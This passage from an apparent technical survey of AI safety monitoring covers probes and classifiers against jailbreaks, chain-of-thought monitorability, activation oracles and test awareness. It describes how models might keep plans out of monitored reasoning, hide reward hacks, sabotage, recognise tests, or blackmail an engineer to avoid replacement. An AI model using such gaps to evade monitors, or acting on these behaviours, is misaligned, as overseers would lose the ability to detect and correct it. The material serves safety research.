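Suppose p is 10% and interrupting a harmless task wastes one hour of work, so stopping loses 0.9 hours on average. If the agent is about to change a file that would take two hours to restore, waiting is better because it loses only 0.2 hours on average. If the agent is about to delete a database that would take 100 hours to rebuild, waiting loses 10 hours on average, so the software should stop it. If the later reading can also be wrong, the expected loss from its mistakes adds to the loss from waiting and belongs on the left-hand side.

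The rule needs an actual probability of failure. If the chance of failure is 0.2%, an operator who reads a raw score of 0.95 as a 95% chance will stop far too many tasks. The losses are also hard to estimate. Gao describes choosing a threshold as a similar balance of benefits and losses, but didn't measure the losses.

Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. The weights reflect how rare attacks are as well as how much each error matters.

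Making the software wait for the probe can slow the response. *Undercurrent*, a library that Khatri (2026) describes, can run a probe before each new token, so that an alarm ends the response at once. It can also run the probe in the background, which adds no delay but may let the model act before the alarm. Alfano and colleagues held back every token until the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and the system produced 4.8% less text per second. Giving the probe its own processor, in addition to the four running Beam, cut the loss in text per second to 0.6%.

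They also replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam. Most detections came before the answer began, and the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had never faced the probe, so these figures don't show how well the probe would detect attacks designed to evade it.

### A cheap first stage

A false alarm does much less harm if it only triggers a second check. Production systems therefore run a probe on all traffic and send suspicious cases to a slower, stronger classifier. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic post by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, reported that linear probes could match a separate classifier 2% of the model's size with almost no extra computation.

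Anthropic's system protects against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced these with an "exchange classifier" that reads the output together with the input. It then added a smaller classifier in front of the exchange classifier, and finally replaced that smaller classifier with a linear probe.

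The probe reads activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A single token with a freak score could block a harmless answer, so the researchers trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens, and in use it keeps a moving average. When that average crosses a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the final score is

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

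with both scores taken before the sigmoid. Combining them helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, their scores were less correlated than those of two text classifiers.

To test each system, people tried to find jailbreaks that worked on eight forbidden questions. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

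| System | Compute, relative to the earlier design | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

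The clearest result is that the final system uses about a fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier alone, though some of that reduction comes from newer classifiers and more efficient software. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model. The final system also had the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks, but one in 198,000 attempts is hard to distinguish from two in 226,000.

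Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system, but their own rebuilt version of that design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. They measured the final rate in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second check. At these rates, a million exchanges would lead to about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. If the probe refused everything it flagged, it would refuse all 55,000.

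Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds in their work on Gemini. Requests that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one are flagged, and a prompted language model classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, and a combined system could have a lower error than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

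### Long contexts

Kramár and colleagues also tested prompts that placed a request among software code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Except where noted in the table, the probes were trained only on short prompts.

| Detector | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% |
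| Attention probe | 0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, highest average over ten tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% |

As in the earlier pooling example, averaging hid short requests and taking the highest score caused false alarms. At the threshold Kramár and colleagues chose, the attention probe raised no false alarms and missed most attacks, although they describe its problem as too many false alarms. The ten-token version did well on both false alarms and missed attacks. Training on long prompts did slightly better but took 22 times the resources.

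Some attacks were harder for the ten-token probe than long prompts were. It missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories. Flash missed 14% of the multi-turn attacks and 21% of the disguised ones.

Anthropic's probe also uses a moving average, but it was trained differently, which may make it less prone to false alarms on long text. Cunningham and colleagues cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens when they compared probes and classifiers offline, so their results offer little evidence about whether it is.

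### Misuse by users and misbehaviour by the model

These systems are mainly meant to catch people who misuse a model. Kramár and colleagues ran their probes only on the input and didn't test whether a probe could stop a response partway through. Alfano and colleagues' probe also monitors what the agent does, but the researchers don't establish how well it would work on a model that deliberately tries to evade monitoring.

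A second stage that reads text suits misuse, because a request for a nerve agent usually looks suspicious to a good classifier given the whole exchange, but a model's lie about its own goal may look ordinary. Suppose the probe gives such a lie a score of 2 before the sigmoid, the classifier gives it −4, and the system refuses when the combined score is above zero. Anthropic's formula gives 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 4 = −0.7, so the second stage cancels a correct alarm. Detecting hidden misbehaviour might need a different second stage, such as follow-up questions or a human investigation, but none of these production tests measured how well that would work.

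The thresholds are also harder to justify. Companies can pay people to attack a model and count how often they succeed, but nobody knows how often a deployed model sabotages its work or hides a goal. The tests of probes on sabotage and reward hacking described earlier used datasets in which misbehaviour was common. Even if their detection rates at 1% false positives are accurate, they are little help in estimating how many alarms in a million ordinary tasks would be real.

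## Probes beside monitors that read the model's reasoning

A reasoning monitor, usually a second language model that reads the chain of thought, can show a reviewer the sentence that raised the alarm, while a probe gives only a number. Models have written things like "Let's sabotage" just before misbehaving, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Such a sentence states an intention, and it often comes early enough for software to block the action or have the model try again.

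Companies usually train reasoning models by rewarding the final answer, whatever reasoning led to it. The reasoning can therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Korbak and colleagues compare the reasoning to activations, since training shapes both only indirectly.

### Why a model may have to write its plan down

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect incriminating reasoning to appear in the text. One is that some tasks take too many steps in sequence for the model to do without writing. A token's vector passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can follow one another. Attention lets later tokens use an earlier token's results, but only at the same layer, so a result that first appears at layer 60 can't get back to layer 10 that way. It can if the model writes it down, because each new token enters at the first layer.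 A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text.

The other reason is that models often reason in writing out of habit, even when they could have worked things out silently, and a monitor can catch misbehaviour in that reasoning too. But this habit is easier to lose than the need to reason in writing, and nobody knows how much each has contributed to the success of reasoning monitors so far.

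Even if the argument from necessity holds, only some of the reasoning has to appear in the text. A model planning to copy its own weights to an outside server might write out the networking steps and leave out the purpose. It could also give words private meanings, though Korbak and colleagues consider this unlikely in current models, which learned to write from human text. And some harmful acts, such as deleting a database, need hardly any planning.

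### How the opportunity can disappear

Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor reasoning fragile because ordinary development decisions could end it. A model's reasoning might drift away from readable English with enough training on outcomes alone. Rewarding the reasoning for being short or inoffensive could teach the model to leave out what a monitor needs. Even training only the answers might change the reasoning, since the same weights produce both. Some researchers are also building models that reason in vectors, which would leave a monitor little or nothing to read.

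Models already leave some influences on their answers out of their written reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models six kinds of hint about the answer to a question and checked whether the models acknowledged using them. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), the models acknowledged the hints in well under 20% of cases. Training on outcomes raised this rate at first but soon stopped helping, and models failed to mention reward hacking even when they hadn't been trained against a monitor.

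Following a hint takes almost no reasoning, so this result mostly concerns habit. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often reveal reward hacks that need many steps and exploration, but frequently carry out more direct ones without mentioning them, as one would expect from Korbak and colleagues' argument. Harmless-looking reasoning before a simple act is therefore weak evidence about that act, as is reasoning that doesn't affect the outcome, which earlier sections discussed.

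Companies have also trained on the reasoning by accident. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the language models that grade responses could see the reasoning during some of its training. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training rollouts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that this had probably done little damage. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees and describes two main lines of evidence. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the grader's rewards, and a general score for how well monitors can use the reasoning stayed fairly constant over the affected training.

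The review also gives an example of a problem this evidence could miss. Suppose the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, or 15 in a million (the review says 150, apparently an arithmetic error), and the grader marks down only those. The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish while its other reasoning, and so the general score, stayed the same. OpenAI also ran experiments that graded the reasoning deliberately, nearly all of them with more affected samples than any released model had. It found little change in the properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, but grading might affect rare mentions of a bad goal differently.

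Redwood's reviewer estimated a 3% chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind, and said that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. Even if the training did suppress it, the reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action when the model took it, but developers could learn less about the model's goals beforehand.

Anthropic has made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

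Tracking such changes requires a measure of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, presents OpenAI's general score and a broad set of tests for it. The group released most of the datasets in April 2026. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a simpler check in which a language model grades the reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer). A model could score well on both while leaving its motive out of the reasoning.

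The latest general assessment, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in the models the institute tests before release. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) likewise says that models' growing ability to work without written reasoning casts doubt on the future of monitors that read it. But it also reports that training explicitly for monitorability improved it, whether or not it had already degraded. It is still unknown whether the gains would survive further training or a model that tries to evade the monitor.

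### What each monitor needs and how it fails

*Monitorability Is Trainable* distinguishes three ways a reasoning monitor can fail. The reasoning may lack the relevant information, it may contain the information in a form nobody can follow, or the monitor may misjudge reasoning that is clear. A better monitor fixes only the third problem. Probes can fail in three corresponding ways. The activations at the chosen layer may lack the signal, they may contain it in a form the probe can't use, or the threshold may be wrong.

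| | Probe | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The model's activations | The full, unedited reasoning text |
| Preparation | Labelled examples, and a new threshold after each model update | A prompt and some test cases |
| Running cost | Almost nothing beyond running the model | A second language model reads thousands of tokens |
| Earliest warning | The end of prefill | After the model has written something relevant |
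| Checking an alarm | Needs other evidence | A person can read the passage |
| Typical miss | A failure unlike the training examples | A plan that never appears in the text |

Probes use less compute than reasoning monitors. This matters most for a system that checks all traffic, and it is why production systems run a probe first. When someone investigates a single incident, readable evidence matters much more than saving compute. A company can also start using a reasoning monitor before it has examples of the failure it is worried about, whereas a supervised probe needs such examples or a good substitute.

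A model's written reasoning can still mislead a reviewer. A passage about deleting a log may describe an idea the model dropped, and an actual deletion may have a cause the model never wrote down. The reviewer can at least compare the passage with what the agent did next. A probe's alarm comes with no passage to compare, which is one reason to ask whether the two monitors would be more useful together.

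### When a second monitor helps

A combination helps to the extent that one monitor catches what the other misses. Consider 100 failures, in 50 of which the model writes its plan down. A reasoning monitor catches 90% of those and 10% of the 50 silent failures, or half of them all. A probe catches 60% of all the failures, and within each group its misses are independent of the reasoning monitor's. The combined result depends on which failures make up the probe's 60%:

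| Written plans the probe catches | Silent failures the probe catches | Failures that at least one monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 90% | 30% | 68% |
| 30% | 90% | 92% |

In the first row, the two monitors together miss 10% × 40% = 4% of the written plans and 90% × 40% = 36% of the silent failures, which averages to 20%. The probe's own detection rate is the same in every row, so a benchmark that reports only that rate can't show how much the probe would add.

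Using both monitors can also increase false alarms. If each flags 0.5% of harmless cases, together they flag between 0.5% and 1%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. A fair comparison would therefore let the reasoning monitor alone flag 1% of harmless cases. If that raised its detection rate from 50% to 70%, the probe in the second row would not be worth adding, at least for accuracy.

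Each of the last two rows is plausible. A probe that reads activations during the reasoning may partly detect the written confession, as the axial probe in *Telling FIBS* seems to have done on the organisms with beliefs about the user's gender. It would then miss some of the same cases as the reasoning monitor. But Anthropic's probe and text classifier tended to make different mistakes on jailbreak attempts. The overlap could be quite different for a model hiding its own plans.

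To measure the overlap, researchers would need to run both monitors on the same failures, including failures the model never mentions in its reasoning, which are hard to collect. Cooney and colleagues kept only lies that were evident in the reasoning, so their tests on models trained to lie can't show how much a probe would add when the reasoning doesn't reveal the lie. Removing the reasoning from finished transcripts is only a partial substitute, because a model that wrote down its plan may have different activations from one that never did.

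Disagreement between the monitors could also be useful. Korbak and colleagues suggest checking whether methods that read the model's internals also pick out the tokens that a reasoning monitor treats as important. If a probe scores a step highly and the reasoning looks harmless, either the probe is wrong or the text leaves something out. A reviewer can't tell which from the score, but a tool that turns activations into words might help.

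### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) demonstrated this on a model fine-tuned to play Taboo, a game in which it had to lead the user to the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle revealed both the goal and the secret word from the activations alone. Adding more kinds of training data kept improving the oracles, including on tasks quite unlike their training tasks.

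*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the standard training as a combination of conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the text before or after the point where the activation was taken. The last task suggests a difficulty with testing oracles, since an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from that text, as any good reader could. In the Taboo case, a reader with the right part of the conversation might also guess "tree".

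An oracle's answer can also come from the wording of the question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that simple rewording moved their own oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a query on bypassing electronic locks, confidently made up a story about memorable brand names. They also point out that researchers using this general approach, including Choi and colleagues in related work, can train these models only on questions whose answers they already know, typically from the prompt, and must then hope that the skill carries over to things they don't know.

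### An autoencoder made of words

The natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built at Anthropic needs no questions or answers. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, reads the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises

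loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. If the description leaves out something important, ĥ will be further from h.

The reconstructor trains by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and activations as targets. The verbaliser trains by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation and receives a higher reward for those that lead to a smaller reconstruction error.

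Untrained copies produce nonsense because language models aren't trained to take middle-layer activations as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and list what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each, then trained both parts on these summaries. The reconstruction accounted for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after this stage, and 60% to 80% after the main training. The descriptions also took on a style, and perhaps some biases, from the summaries, which Opus 4.5 had inferred from the text without seeing the other model's activations.

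The loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. The two parts could develop a private code, so the researchers tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions contain many falsehoods. For a text on Korean history, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad claims about the topic were right more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim also tended to hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so the descriptions did not become more truthful as the reconstruction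 improved. All these checks covered claims about the text, which a reader can verify. Falsehoods may be more or less common in claims about what the model is thinking.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested whether it would resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair. In one run, the model did not blackmail him, and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the autoencoder's description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

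To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model grade the descriptions. A transcript counted as aware if any of the 50 descriptions clearly referred to a test. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. But even rare errors add up over 50 descriptions, as false alarms do over a long task. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by mistake.

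Nobody can look up what the model believed, so the researchers changed things that should affect the belief and watched whether the measure followed:

- They compared tests with real use. The measure was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Among 50 coding sessions by Anthropic staff it flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.
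- They steered the model along directions computed from prompts that told it that it was being tested. On all six evaluations in the main experiment, steering towards awareness raised the measure and steering away lowered it.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use. The measure stayed the same or fell on every one, though several of the differences were within the noise.

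The steering result is less informative than it looks because the researchers added the steering vector at every layer, including the one the verbaliser reads, so the verbaliser may have described what they had added. In the other two checks, the verbaliser, which began as a copy of Opus 4.6, could itself recognise signs of a test in the activation, even if Opus 4.6 had drawn no such conclusion. Rewriting an exam question as a chat message also changes its format, and format changes alone misled some of the test-awareness probes described earlier. The experiments are good evidence that the activations carry information about being in a test when the reasoning doesn't mention it, but weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested.

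Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat the percentages as estimates of how strongly the model suspects a test. On the blackmail evaluation, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model wrote about being tested. A sample of fifty tokens from a long response usually misses the sentence that mentions the test, and even tokens right next to that sentence gave no sign of awareness. A monitor that read the reasoning did better on this evaluation.

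A separate experiment tested whether a description reflects something the model uses. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, although the reward appeared in the descriptions. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. The result is causal evidence, but the original behaviour was fragile and didn't reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

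The autoencoder also helped AI agents audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases in the model that scored its answers. Agents with the autoencoder could identify this root cause without access to the training data. But an autoencoder for a later layer described individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and never the idea that connected them.

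The autoencoder takes too much compute for monitoring. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens of output, so reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million. The researchers consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. A probe can score all 10,000 tokens with almost no compute, but it detects only what it was trained to detect. A sensible approach would be to use probes to select the moments worth examining and the autoencoder to suggest what was happening there, then to test any suggestion that matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worked this way on an arithmetic problem where Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's wrong result. The descriptions suggested that the model was using an answer it had already computed, and a separate causal analysis supported this.

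### What a silent probe adds to a safety argument

Developers increasingly publish structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers what such an argument would need if it relied on reasoning monitors. Developers would have to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without written reasoning, and that the reasoning stays readable. A probe might catch what these monitors miss, since it can read computation that never reaches the text, but it is unclear how much safer we should consider a model if the probe flags nothing during testing.

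Say there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that a probe catches 90% of such goals in model organisms. Ignoring false alarms, silence would lower the chance to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

But a goal that arose by accident may look different inside the model from one that researchers implanted. If there is only a 50% chance that the probe works on accidental goals, it would detect 45% of them on average, and a negative reading would lower the chance that the model has such a goal only to 5.8%. A probe with a perfect record on model organisms would lower it only to 5.3%. A thousand more negative readings wouldn't help much either, because a probe that can't detect this kind of goal would never fire on it. Better evidence that the probe transfers to accidental goals would help more than a higher score on model organisms.

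A model that recognises a test may also behave well for that reason. A probe for deception or sabotage would then correctly find nothing, but this would be weak evidence about the model's behaviour outside tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, depends partly on an assessment of this kind. It claims that severe misalignment across many contexts is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, given Anthropic's alignment tests, but it lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A measure of unspoken test awareness is directly relevant to that limitation, even if it can't show how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

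Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for the evaluation organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

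The same standard applies when a probe finds nothing. The developer has to show that the probe would probably have found something if the model had been dangerous. As models become more capable, developers will be less able to argue that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited, and they will have to rely more on this kind of evidence.

The standard is easier to meet for a claim about catching harmful actions than for one about ruling out hidden goals. Testers can instruct an agent to attempt sabotage in realistic tasks without the monitors catching it, and count how often it succeeds. The count doesn't depend on what the agent believes, though it will be too low if real sabotage looks different from the sabotage in the tests. Such tests also need outside scrutiny. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, Jurkovic and colleagues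 came to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
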